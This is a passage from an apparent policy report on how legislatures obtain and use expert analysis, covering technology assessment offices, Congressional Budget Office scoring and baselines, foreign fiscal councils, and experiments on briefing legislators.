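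Transformer also mentions Britain's AI Security Institute, which can pay more than the usual civil service salaries to attract experts. The institute is part of a government department, so it adds expertise to the side that drafts policy. Members of Parliament who rely on it to judge the government's AI policy are in much the same position as Miller's committee was when it relied on the Bureau of the Budget.

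### Checking the Commission's own case

In the European Union, the European Commission drafts nearly all legislation. It publishes an impact assessment with major proposals, which sets out the problem, compares options and explains why the Commission prefers one. The Commission's own board reviews these assessments before publication. The European Parliament's research service then appraises them for the committees that will work on the proposals.

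Its analysts ask whether the Commission has defined the problem properly, considered realistic options and supported its claims with evidence. They also check whether the proposal matches the option the assessment recommended. They do not usually repeat the Commission's calculations, which makes the appraisals quick enough to arrive near the start of a committee's work. The committee can order a further study if the appraisal reveals a serious gap, and it can also commission an assessment of its own major amendments.

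Testing a drafter's reasoning this way takes little effort, and Congress has no routine equivalent for technical proposals. The check works best against a bad argument. A well-written assessment that leaves out an attractive option, or uses data the analysts cannot see, may pass easily. The committees may also ignore an appraisal, and the Commission does not have to change its proposal in response. Appraisals show weaknesses to members who want to use them, but their effect on the laws is much harder to establish.

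### Denmark's citizens

The Danish Board of Technology became known for the consensus conference, in which about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of a technology study it, question experts and write recommendations for politicians. After an early conference on gene technology, the Danish parliament excluded genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme. Richard Sclove, who criticised OTA for hiding value judgments, recommended such methods for a new American office because they let people outside organised groups discuss what a technology should be for.

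The Danish state stopped funding the board after 2011, despite its popularity abroad, and the board continued as an independent foundation that earns money from projects. A foundation can choose its subjects more freely than a parliamentary office can, but it has to find clients, and members of parliament have less reason to regard it as theirs. Denmark's board lost its funding even though it had involved the public much more than OTA had, so a revived American office should not count on public participation to protect its own funding.

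### Has OTA's absence done any harm?

Supporters of a revival often blame poor or missing technology laws on the lack of OTA. The Belfer Center attributed "ineffective or absent" legislation to gaps in Congress's expertise. But Congress also fails to pass laws on subjects it understands well, because the parties disagree or the Senate's rules let a minority block a bill. Sean Casten of Illinois, one of the new bill's sponsors, asked how many revolutionary technologies Congress had failed to fund in favour of dead ends, but neither he nor anyone else has offered a number.

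Tudor recounts that after someone sent anthrax through the post in 2001, members of Congress at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction, which had estimated how many people an anthrax attack on Washington could kill. This is good evidence that OTA's work stayed useful for years, but it does little to show that abolishing the office did harm, since members still had the report when they needed it. Any harm would have come later and on newer subjects, as the old reports went out of date.

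GAO measures its value partly by money saved, and reported $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2025. That method suits an audit that finds improper payments. A technology assessment might persuade a committee to ask for a different design or never to start a project, and the method would miss much of the assessment's value because nobody records the cost of a programme that Congress did not approve.

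Researchers could look for faults in large technical programmes that Congress approved after 1995, choosing faults that GAO found only after the money was spent. An outside panel, using only documents available before the vote, could then judge whether an 18-month study would have caught those faults. Hindsight would make some faults look more obvious than they were, so the panel should also review programmes that succeeded, without knowing which ones had succeeded.

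A fairer test would use future requests. When GAO has more requests than it can handle, it could draw lots among equally urgent ones to decide which to do first. Researchers could then compare what committees did after receiving a study with what the other committees did. Committees would probably resist the lottery, but some already wait for months, and it would at least give Congress evidence about how useful the studies are.

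## How does a budget office test an executive's figures?

A budget office's work is easier to judge than a technology assessor's because so much of it is numbers. Members can compare the office's estimate with the executive's before they vote, and for some estimates researchers can later check which was closer. In Washington the executive's figures come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the successor to the Bureau of the Budget that Miller's committee relied on. Congress gets its own figures from CBO and, for taxes, from the staff of its Joint Committee on Taxation.

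### From a bill to a number

A score starts from the baseline, which is CBO's projection of every main source of revenue and every spending account for this year and the next ten under current law. Congress has written most of the rules for the baseline into law, so the analysts can't just project what they think is most likely to happen. If a tax cut is due to expire in two years, they normally assume that it will, even if every member of Congress expects it to be extended.

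The analysts then estimate how people would respond if the bill passed. CBO (2025) lists these responses among six common sources of uncertainty in its estimates, along with broadly worded bills and a lack of data. This step depends heavily on the executive's records. Swagel told the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress in 2021 that his office had more than three dozen agreements giving it access to protected data. He also said his staff were spending more time helping committees while they drafted bills, so some of CBO's influence never appears in a published score.

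Finally, the analysts add up the bill's effects, usually over ten years, and compare the total with the baseline. Suppose households can claim a $1,000 tax credit for insulating their homes. One million claim it each year, and it expires after two more years. The executive proposes to raise the credit to $1,500 immediately and make it permanent, and says this would cost $5 billion over ten years because a million households would each receive an extra $500 a year.

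A budget office would question two assumptions behind that figure. A larger credit would persuade more people to insulate, perhaps 1.4 million households a year, so the government would pay out $21 billion over the decade rather than $15 billion. The executive also assumed that the old credit would have continued, at a cost of $10 billion, but under current law it would cost only $2 billion before it expired. The office's score is therefore $19 billion, almost four times the executive's $5 billion.

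| Households claiming each year | Score if the old credit would have continued | Score if the old credit would have expired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| 1.4 million | $11 billion | $19 billion |

Tax records will eventually show how many households claimed the credit, which can settle one of these disagreements. The other is over a convention, Congress's choice of baseline, which doesn't affect how much the Treasury pays out.

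The score matters because Congress's own rules depend on it. The two chambers set budget targets for their committees, and members can object to a bill that misses them. In 2025, for example, Congress told the Senate Banking Committee to find at least $1 billion of savings through 2034. CBO estimated that the committee's measures would save $1.7 billion, enough to meet the target, according to the American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. The targets were part of reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate.

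CBO does not enforce any of this. It stresses that the official scorekeepers are the House and Senate Budget Committees. Their rules can make a score less informative. For example, when a bill gives the tax authorities more staff, the guidelines generally stop Congress from counting the extra tax those staff would collect, so the bill appears only as a cost.

### Two presidents' health plans

*The Congressional Budget Office at Middle Age* (2016) quotes a former director, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, on how his office approached people who came to promote a policy. They started from the assumption that they were right, he said, whereas "CBO's null is you're wrong." (A null hypothesis is the assumption a researcher holds until the evidence overturns it.)

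In February 1994, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) tested the administration's figures for President Clinton's health plan, which would have guaranteed insurance for everyone and made employers pay much of the cost. The administration had said the plan would reduce deficits by about $59 billion between 1995 and 2000. CBO estimated that it would add $74 billion, mainly because CBO expected higher insurance premiums and therefore larger subsidies. CBO agreed that the plan would eventually reduce the country's total spending on health.

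CBO also decided that the compulsory premiums belonged in the federal budget. This was an accounting judgment, not a forecast, but it helped opponents who wanted to call the premiums a tax. Congress never passed the plan, so nobody can say whose estimate was better.

In March 2017 CBO estimated that the House Republicans' bill to replace the Affordable Care Act, a bill President Trump supported, would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years and leave 24 million more people without insurance in 2026. The health secretary, Tom Price, strongly disagreed with the insurance figure. Politico then reported that an internal analysis by OMB's staff had put the number at 26 million. The White House replied that its staff had only been trying to predict what CBO would say. Even if that was true, the administration was disputing CBO's figure without publishing an alternative.

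The replacement failed in the Senate, but a later law tested one of CBO's assumptions. Much of the projected loss of coverage came from ending the penalty for going without insurance, and Congress abolished that penalty at the end of 2017, with effect from 2019. CBO had expected this to leave 4 million more people uninsured in the first year, but the Census Bureau's count of uninsured people rose by about 1 million. CBO had already cut its estimate of the penalty's effect by about a third in 2018, and it probably should have cut it further. The projected 24 million was therefore very likely too high, although many people would still have lost coverage through the bill's cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

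### One law at two prices

In 2025 the dispute was mostly about the baseline. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act made most of them permanent. CBO's final estimate was that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits through 2034, but it also estimated that the law would reduce deficits by $366 billion. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports both figures, which cover the same taxes and spending but use different baselines.

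For the first figure, CBO assumed, as the law requires, that the tax cuts would otherwise have expired. For the second, it used a baseline that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted so that the cuts continued. Extending them then cost nothing, much as extending the old insulation credit would if the baseline already included it. The change of baseline accounts for the whole difference of nearly $3.8 trillion.

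Senate Republicans needed the second figure because of the rules for reconciliation. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the tax part of the bill would add more to deficits by 2034 than the $1.5 trillion limit Congress had set, and whether it would add to deficits after 2034, which reconciliation bills may not do. CBO answered yes to both in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025), and put the ten-year cost at nearly $3.5 trillion. Measured against the chairman's baseline, the same provisions saved $0.3 trillion and did not add to deficits after 2034, so they satisfied both rules.

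A reasonable argument for the chairman's baseline is that it would treat spending and tax cuts more consistently. CBO must already assume that many large spending programmes will continue after their legal end date, but that most expiring tax cuts will end. However, Congress used the other rule in 2017, when it kept that year's bill within its limit partly by setting the tax cuts to expire. The 2017 score therefore left out most of their cost after 2025. If the 2025 score leaves it out as well, no score that Congress uses to enforce its rules will ever include it.

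CBO could not stop the Senate from changing the baseline, but it calculated the bill's cost under both baselines and published the two estimates a day apart, before the Senate voted. Members and reporters could see that the bill looked cheaper only because the baseline had changed.

White House budget director Russell Vought said that the House version would reduce deficits by $1.4 trillion, as Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides* reports, and he too assumed that the tax cuts would otherwise have continued. CBO estimated that it would add $2.4 trillion. Administration officials also argued that faster economic growth would make up for lost revenue. OMB expected growth of about 3 percent a year, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*, whereas CBO expected it to settle at about 1.8 percent, close to most outside forecasts. (CRFB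 is the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits.) House rules also required CBO to estimate the bill's effect on growth. Its estimate of the cost then rose to about $2.8 trillion, because it expected higher interest rates on government debt to outweigh the benefits of growth.

Democratic administrations produce optimistic figures too. OMB said President Biden's 2025 budget would reduce deficits by $2.4 trillion over ten years. CBO estimated a reduction of $1.4 trillion for the same proposals, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2025 Budget*.

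### Canada's fighters and a British budget

Many other countries now have a similar body, usually called a fiscal council. Davoodi, Elger and colleagues (2022), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, counted 51 at the end of 2021. The councils' powers vary a good deal, and two episodes suggest why this matters.

In 2010 the Canadian government announced that it would buy 65 F-35 fighter aircraft. It put the cost at about C$16 billion, including 20 years of maintenance. The following March Kevin Page, who held the new post of parliamentary budget officer, estimated the cost at US$29.3 billion over 30 years. The two currencies were then worth about the same. Some of the difference came from the ten extra years. Page did not have the defence department's detailed figures, so his staff based the estimate on the long-term rise in the cost of fighters per kilogram.

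The government rejected Page's estimate. In April 2012 the auditor general revealed that, before announcing the purchase, the department had privately estimated the cost at C$25 billion over 20 years. By the end of that year a study by the accountants KPMG had put the cost at nearly C$46 billion over 42 years, and the government restarted the process of choosing an aircraft. Page's rough estimate was much closer to the private figure than the department's public figure was. He was less clearly right about the purchase price. He expected each aircraft to cost almost US$150 million, but the basic model later sold for about US$80 million, though the two prices do not cover exactly the same items.

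Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility writes the official forecast that the government itself uses, and normally publishes it alongside the budget. When Kwasi Kwarteng became chancellor in September 2022, the office sent him a draft forecast and offered to update it. He went ahead without a forecast, and on September 23 announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, on top of large energy subsidies. Within days the pound reached a record low against the dollar, and the government's borrowing costs rose so fast that the Bank of England had to buy government bonds. A new chancellor cancelled most of the tax cuts on October 17.

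A published forecast might not have prevented this. Investors were reacting to the tax cuts as well as to the missing forecast, and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly made the fall much worse. But the chancellor could leave Parliament without an official estimate by not asking for one, which a president cannot do to Congress. Congressional leaders choose CBO's director, and the office estimates a bill's budgetary effects whether or not the White House wants it to. Parliament partly fixed the problem in 2024 with a law that lets the British office publish its own assessment if a government announces very large measures without requesting a forecast.

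### Does competition improve forecasts?

CBO compares its projections with the results every year. Its latest review, *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (CBO 2026), adjusts the projections made in June 2024 for laws passed afterwards and compares them with what the government collected and spent. The review also gives the average size of past errors, regardless of whether the projections were too high or too low.

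| | Error for 2025 | Average past error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 percent too low | 6 percent |
| Spending | 2 percent too low | 3 percent |
| Deficit | Too high by 0.7 percent of GDP | 1.1 percent of GDP |

The deficit figure makes CBO's projections look more accurate than they were, because two errors partly cancelled out. CBO underestimated revenue by $334 billion and spending by $121 billion. More than a third of the revenue error came from tariffs. CBO had projected $76 billion from customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion after President Trump raised the rates. CBO has agreed with the budget committees not to include such a change until the administration has taken clear official action. Excluding customs duties, its error on the deficit was only 0.3 percent of GDP.

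CBO's deficit projections are much less accurate in some years. CBO (2023) reported that it had expected a deficit of $1.0 trillion for fiscal year 2023 and that the actual deficit was twice that. The error was 3.9 percent of GDP, more than three times the usual size. CBO had put spending 9 percent too low and revenue 11 percent too high, so this time both errors made the projected deficit too small.

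These reviews test the baseline one year ahead and provide little evidence about the accuracy of individual scores. An average error of 1.1 percent of GDP is now more than $300 billion, which is larger than the effect of nearly any bill in a single year. A score also estimates the difference between what would happen with the bill and without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

Supporters of CBO hoped that a rival would improve the executive's forecasts. Krause and Douglas (2006) tested this in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?* by examining OMB's projections before and after CBO began work in 1975, and by comparing the two offices. They found that OMB's projections had often become less accurate after CBO arrived. CBO's projections were about as good as OMB's, and the two offices appeared to share both public and private information.

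This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that competition automatically improves forecasting. It is weaker evidence that CBO made OMB worse, because much else changed in the American economy after the mid-1970s. The finding about shared information matters more for a ratifier. Two offices that use the same data and similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement offers little reassurance. CBO's own comparisons of economic forecasts over several decades found that when its forecasts were badly wrong, those of the administration and private forecasters were usually wrong in the same direction.

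But Krause and Douglas measured average accuracy, and a second office may be most useful when the first has a reason to bias its figures. Engstrom and Kernell, in *Serving Competing Principals*, compared the two offices' estimates of the president's budget from 1978 onwards. The differences were associated with which party controlled Congress and which held the presidency. This suggests that politics influences at least one of the offices, but not which one. Presidents may also propose more disputable savings when they face a hostile Congress, which could lead two honest offices to disagree more often.

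The evidence from other countries is more encouraging. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent fiscal councils*, used a 2016 International Monetary Fund dataset to compare countries with and without a fiscal council. Governments with a council tended to produce more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and they complied better with their own limits on deficits and debt. Beetsma and colleagues called this evidence tentative. A country that takes its budget seriously is more likely to set up a council, and would probably forecast better than others even without one.

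Căpraru, Georgescu and Sprincean (2022) examined causation in *Do independent fiscal institutions cause better fiscal outcomes in the European Union?* Europe is a good place to study this because EU rules adopted in 2013 required euro countries to have an independent body produce or endorse their economic forecasts. Governments that created a fiscal council only because the rules required it are a better test than those that volunteered. But the rules came just after a debt crisis, when lenders and the European Commission were also pressing these governments to be more careful, so it is still difficult to isolate the councils' effect.

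### A saving that became a cost

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 changed Medicare Part D, the programme through which older and disabled Americans get subsidised drug coverage from private insurers. It let the government negotiate some drug prices and made manufacturers pay rebates if prices rose faster than inflation. It also limited what patients pay out of pocket each year. CBO estimated that negotiation would save $96 billion by 2031 and the rebates $63 billion, while the new limit and related changes to the benefit would cost $30 billion. The three together would reduce deficits by $129 billion.

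In a letter of July 2026, *Developments in CBO's Projections for Medicare Part D*, CBO reported that it now expects them to increase deficits over the same period. Negotiation and rebates have saved less than CBO estimated, and the changes to the benefit have cost far more because people are using more drugs than it anticipated. In *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign*, CRFB roughly estimates the cost of those changes at $200 billion to $300 billion, seven to ten times the original figure.

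CBO most likely misjudged how patients behave, a mistake like the one in the insulation example. Patients who had to pay part of the price were apparently choosing cheaper drugs, or doing without, more often than analysts had realised. Once the law limited what they paid, they had less reason to do either. Others missed this too, since CRFB reports that estimators had expected similar proposals from both parties to cost little or even save money.

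Another provision made taxpayers pay for most of the error. Patients' premiums used to cover 25.5 percent of the cost of the basic benefit, but the law limited the growth of the standard premium to 6 percent a year, so the government pays nearly all of any unexpected increase. The Biden administration then added temporary subsidies to hold premiums down further. MedPAC (2026), the independent commission that advises Congress on Medicare, calculates that the average basic premium is $13 a month in 2026 and would have been $75 based on insurers' bids.

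Estimates are especially unreliable when a small total is the difference between two large amounts. CRFB gives the example of a policy with $500 billion in costs and $490 billion in savings. An error of 2 percent on either side could double the net cost or eliminate it. Members who saw only the $10 billion could not tell how uncertain it was. *The American Prospect* makes a similar complaint about CBO's baseline tables, in which "hard numbers" hide the assumptions behind them.

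In October 2024, CBO told Congress in *Developments in Medicare's Prescription Drug Benefit* that it had probably underestimated the cost of the new benefit. It had projected a 26 percent increase in costs per person for 2025, but insurers' bids implied 42 percent. In November 2025 it published a call for outside research on the subject. Three months later it raised its projection of Part D spending through 2035 by $0.6 trillion, according to a letter from Republican chairmen published by the House Budget Committee (2026). The chairmen have since used the increase to attack the law, but part of the increase has other causes, such as new weight-loss drugs and higher inflation.

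The correction came too late for the members who voted in August 2022, but it is still valuable because Congress can change the premium limit and CBO can use what it has learned in its next estimate. A published record also lets outsiders look for bias. When Congress created Part D in 2003, CBO estimated that the drug benefit would cost $409 billion over ten years and stood by that figure under questioning. CBPP's *CBO Findings Refute the Medicare Part D Myth* explains that the benefit cost less because many drugs lost their patents, fewer new ones came to market and fewer people enrolled than expected. CBO thus overestimated the cost of a Republican president's drug benefit and underestimated the cost of a Democratic president's changes to it. Both errors were large and happened to suit the Democrats, but two cases are too few to show bias, and CBO was not alone in either mistake. In 2003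 Medicare's actuaries, who worked for the Republican administration, also greatly overestimated national drug spending.

Outsiders can't make this kind of check when nobody measures the error. If an official claims that growth will pay for a tax cut without saying how much growth or in which years, nobody can later show that the claim was wrong. The official then has no reason to be more careful next time, and legislators can't learn how much to discount the official's claims.

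CBO does not always meet this standard. In *CBO's Medicare Part D Score Revision Has Costly Implications*, the National Taxpayers Union complains that the office changed its 2018 estimate of a drug provision without announcing it, and that its director did not mention the change at two hearings that April. More importantly, CBO rarely evaluates individual scores afterward, because it cannot observe what would have happened without the law. It could still check the parts that leave a record by naming, with each major score, a few quantities the estimate depends on, such as insurers' bids, enrollment or the number of households claiming a credit, and reporting on them two and five years later.

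## Does more expertise change what legislatures do?

Case histories, such as that of OTA's missile defence reports, cannot show how members would have voted without the reports. Political scientists have therefore compared legislatures with more staff, money or pay to those with less, and a few have run experiments with legislators.

### Presidents facing a hostile Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, which courts generally treat as law unless it conflicts with a statute or the Constitution. Several studies of the years after the Second World War found that presidents issued fewer orders when the other party controlled Congress, even though an order lets a president change policy without a vote. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, argued that whether presidents issue fewer orders in this situation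 depends on Congress's analytic capacity. A Congress with few staff has to write vague laws, which leave a president room to act alone. With more staff, it can write specific instructions for agencies into law and check whether they have followed them.

They counted the orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones, and split the period at 1945, shortly before Congress nearly doubled its committee staff. They also allowed for wars, inflation, the size of government and differences between individual presidents. When the other party held at least one chamber, presidents issued 55 percent more orders a year before 1945, but 10 percent fewer from 1945 on, than when their own party held both.

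The first figure depends on only six years of divided government: 1911–12, 1919–20 and 1931–32. Each pair came at the end of a presidency, just before the president's party lost the White House, and departing presidents have reasons to hurry out orders however many staff Congress has. But Bolton and Thrower accounted for a president's final year. They also found the same pattern when they used the president's ideological distance from Congress, which varies much more than party control does. The second figure is more fragile, because the 10 percent fall is no longer statistically significant if the later period starts in 1946 rather than 1945.

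In a second analysis, Bolton and Thrower dropped the dividing date and found that the effect of divided government changed in the direction they expected as Congress spent more on itself or hired more committee staff. Their estimates imply that a hostile Congress begins to reduce the number of orders once it has very roughly 1,100 committee staff. That does not fit well with a break in 1945, because committees had only a little over 300 staff in 1914 and probably still had well under 1,100 in 1950. The staff numbers before 1947 are also mostly estimates, based on actual counts for only 1914, 1930 and 1935.

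Disclosure rules changed as well as staffing. From 1935 the government had to publish every executive order, and from 1946 agencies had to give notice of many new rules and invite comments. Bolton and Thrower treat both laws as part of Congress's capacity because the laws gave members information. But a publication rule costs far less than a permanent staff, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. Presidents may also have turned to memoranda and security directives, which a count of executive orders leaves out.

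Comparing states with strong and weak legislatures in the same year helps with some of these problems. Bolton and Thrower's later book examines thousands of governors' orders and again finds that governors' power depends on legislative capacity, according to the Hoover Institution. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, add that a legislature restrains an executive only if it can retaliate, which is harder when the parties are polarised and majorities are thin. Members whose analysts tell them that an order oversteps the law still need the votes to reverse it.

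### Longer laws where legislators are better paid

Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, measured how tightly state legislatures instructed their health departments. They counted the words in the new Medicaid legislation each state enacted in 1995 and 1996, reasoning that more words leave officials less freedom. Alaska, for example, used about 600 words to tell its health department to begin managed-care pilots. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 for a similar project, specifying who should enrol, who might be refused and where clinics should be. State totals ranged from 216 words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California.

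They measured capacity by legislators' pay, on the grounds that better-paid members stay longer and do not need a second job. In the 38 states they studied outside the South, pay mattered mainly when both chambers opposed the governor. In those states, each extra $10,000 of pay went with about 22,500 more words of legislation, nearly as many as the average state enacted in total. When the governor's party controlled both chambers, pay made no detectable difference. Among legislatures opposed to the governor, those that could veto agencies' rules also wrote about 25,500 fewer words than those that could not.

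Legislators thus seem to have used their capacity when they distrusted the executive and had no easier way to control it. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a committee gains little from its own analyst if it wants nearly what the department wants. But the pattern did not hold in the southern states. Huber and colleagues had expected a weaker effect there because the parties disagreed less about policy, but one could also read the result as a failed test of the theory.

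Word counts are a crude measure, since a long law may have come from a lobbyist, and pay is an indirect one, since a well-paid legislator may know nothing about health insurance. Boushey and McGrath (2016) make a similar argument about part-time legislatures, which they expect to set vague goals and leave the details to expert agencies. Both arguments matter to a ratifier only if agencies follow detailed instructions more faithfully than vague ones. Vakilifathi (2018), in *What is the Effect of Statutory Discretion on Agency Loss?*, pointed out that researchers had assumed this without checking it.

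### Why strong legislatures may differ in other ways

Legislatures don't acquire expert staff at random. Congress enlarged its committee staffs in 1946 because members of both parties thought the executive had grown too powerful. Members that concerned might have written tighter laws without more staff, so the studies may overestimate the staff's effect, just as comparisons between countries may overestimate the effect of fiscal councils. The studies could also underestimate the staff's effect if legislatures hire analysts mainly when the executive is especially hard to control, because the best-staffed legislatures would then also have the most trouble controlling it.

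The comparison between states has the same weakness. States that pay legislators well tend to be large, and their health programmes may need longer laws regardless of who writes them. Huber and colleagues allowed for Medicaid spending per person and treated California separately, but they could not allow for every such difference. Researchers cannot solve the problem by studying one state closely, either. *Deliberate Discretion?*, a later book on the same theory, reports in its chapter on Michigan that the state's legislative capacity did not change during the years it covers, so the chapter could not compare laws written at different levels of capacity.

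Comparing individual legislators is no easier. Party leaders choose whom to inform, and members who care about a subject inform themselves. If a bill's supporters know more about it than its opponents do, they may have learned about it because they already supported it.

### Briefing legislators at random

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which legislators would hear about which bills. He worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus of an unnamed state legislature, where information about veterans' bills was unusually scarce. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs. After the committee closed, the share of veterans' bills that a typical House member cosponsored (formally put their name to) fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent, while members' support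 for other bills did not fall in the same way. This suggests that closing a source of expertise can change what legislators do, although the committee may also have encouraged members to support these bills.

For the experiment, Zelizer chose 76 legislators and 16 veterans' bills, then randomly assigned each legislator four of the bills. All 76 agreed to meet him. He met them one at a time and went through a short research report on each of their four bills, covering the problem, the current law and the cost. One bill would have exempted officer-training courses from the limit on how many credits a scholarship student could take, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

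The table shows how often legislators cosponsored bills with and without a briefing. One bill had a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings criticised. The figures for that bill and for the other 15 are calculated from his published percentages.

| Bills | Cosponsored without a briefing | Cosponsored after a briefing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 74 of 912 (8.1 percent) | 41 of 304 (13.5 percent) |
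| The bill with the error | 43 of 55 (78 percent) | 13 of 21 (62 percent) |
| The other 15 | 31 of 857 (3.6 percent) | 28 of 283 (9.9 percent) |

Zelizer reports that briefings made legislators more likely to sign a bill by 5.4 percentage points overall, or about 16 extra signatures, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. Favourable briefings had a larger effect than this, because the overall figure includes one bill that legislators were less likely to sign after a briefing. On the other 15 bills, they were nearly three times as likely to sign after a briefing, though very few signed without one.

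The briefings worked almost entirely on legislators who had often backed the sponsor's other bills, and made little or no difference to those who rarely had. Crawford and Sobel's model would predict this if legislators judged the information by who had sponsored the bill, but Zelizer treats the result only as consistent with the theory, because he could not assign legislators' sympathies at random. The result also means that better information can push members further apart, since a bill's natural supporters sign on to it while the rest stay where they were.

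Legislators could have found most of the material themselves, since it came from the bills' text, the legislature's own fiscal office and published research. The experiment therefore tested the value of delivering and explaining analysis more than the value of producing it. This fits the Belfer Center's view that Congress's main problem is absorbing advice.

It is less clear whether the legislators responded to the analysis or just to the visit, because no group received a friendly visit that mentioned the bills without analysing them. Zelizer answers that the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which everyone eventually heard about, as for bills that did not. Only six of the 16 bills reached the floor, so this evidence is only suggestive.

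Two further experiments looked at how information spreads between legislators. In the first, legislators who shared an office with someone Zelizer had briefed were also more likely to cosponsor the bill. The effect was nearly 80 percent as large as that of a direct briefing, but it appeared only for bills that reached the floor. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer concludes that persuading one member can also win over others. This is somewhat encouraging for a support agency with a small staff, although its mistakes would presumably spread in the same way.

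In the other experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills chosen at random. Those bills gained support, mostly from members of the party that had not sponsored them. Normally, members were less likely to support a bill if its sponsor belonged to the other party, even when the sponsor's views were just as close to their own. Discussion nearly eliminated that difference.

*Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a non-partisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. This is some of the best evidence that a ratifier's own staff have an advantage over outsiders who bring information. The advantage may not hold on more divisive subjects. Zelizer himself doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about President Obama's health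 law.

Legislators do not welcome every kind of information. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought and misjudged their constituents' opinions as a result. They may value technical help more because they know they lack it, whereas most believe they already understand their voters. It is also harder to turn away a colleague's intern than to ignore poll results.

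### Congressional offices and Brazilian mayors

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices either to a programme that put them in touch with researchers on child and family policy or to a comparison group. Offices in the programme later introduced more bills on the subject whose text referred to research or evidence. They also placed 7 percent more value on using evidence to understand a problem, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*.

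The second result comes from surveys, and staff who have just received free help from researchers may feel obliged to say that research is valuable. The bills are better evidence because introducing one is a public act. But a bill can mention research either because its sponsor relied on some or because it orders an agency to collect some, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trial with state legislators, but it measured their use of research in public statements, which are even further from a vote than introducing a bill.

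The largest experiment involved officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities rather than a legislature (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021, *How Research Affects Policy*). In one part, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more highly, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In another part, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, and their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

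This is a stronger result than a signature on a bill, because the local governments adopted the policy. But a mayor heads the executive branch and can send letters without winning over a hostile majority. The letters were also cheap and uncontroversial. In this report's terms, the experiment shows that better information can improve a drafter's work, but it gives only indirect evidence about ratifiers.

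### To learn, to argue, or not at all

A legislator can read analysis before deciding and let it shape the decision, or use it to defend a decision already made. Many reports go unused because no legislator reads them in time.

In *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making*, Whiteman (1985) studied how congressional committees used OTA's work. He separated "substantive" use, which helps people form a position, from "strategic" use, which helps them argue for one they already hold. "Elaborative" use falls between the two and helps people refine a position without abandoning it. For example, a committee already committed to funding missile defence might have used OTA's findings to decide to protect silos instead of cities.

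Weiss (1989) interviewed committee staff for *Congressional Committees as Users of Analysis* and found that they often wanted analysis to support a position they already had. Analysis could also alert them to a problem, help them improve a proposal or gradually change how they thought about a subject. This gradual change is especially hard to detect, because people seldom remember which report first gave them an idea.

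Using analysis to defend a position has some value, because a member who has to produce a figure in a debate gives opponents something to check. But as with Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, this helps the legislature only if the other side has analysts too.

Staff turnover probably reduces all these uses. In the Congressional Capacity Survey, conducted in 2017 and 2019, most congressional staff who handled policy had only a year or two of experience in Congress. A typical legislative aide worked on two to six subjects every day. Someone with a year's experience may have arrived after their committee requested an 18-month study, and may never learn that it exists. Staff who had served longer knew measurably more about policy and procedure, whatever subjects they covered, perhaps because they had learned from experience or because better-informed staff choose to stay.

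Slow research is a common complaint outside Congress too, according to *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review of earlier studies. The California legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* all thought that creating and expanding independent research agencies would do most to increase their use of evidence. Their support is encouraging, but it is easy to give, like the praise for OTA in the 1990 staff survey. Legislators who agree to an interview about research are also probably more interested in research than their colleagues.

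Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) compared the parties in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, using citations of scientific papers in congressional committee documents and think tank reports. Committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as Republican ones. A citation shows that someone found a paper, but not whether the committee learned from it or added it to a case it had already made, so the gap in learning could be larger or smaller than the gap in citations.

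### Where the evidence conflicts

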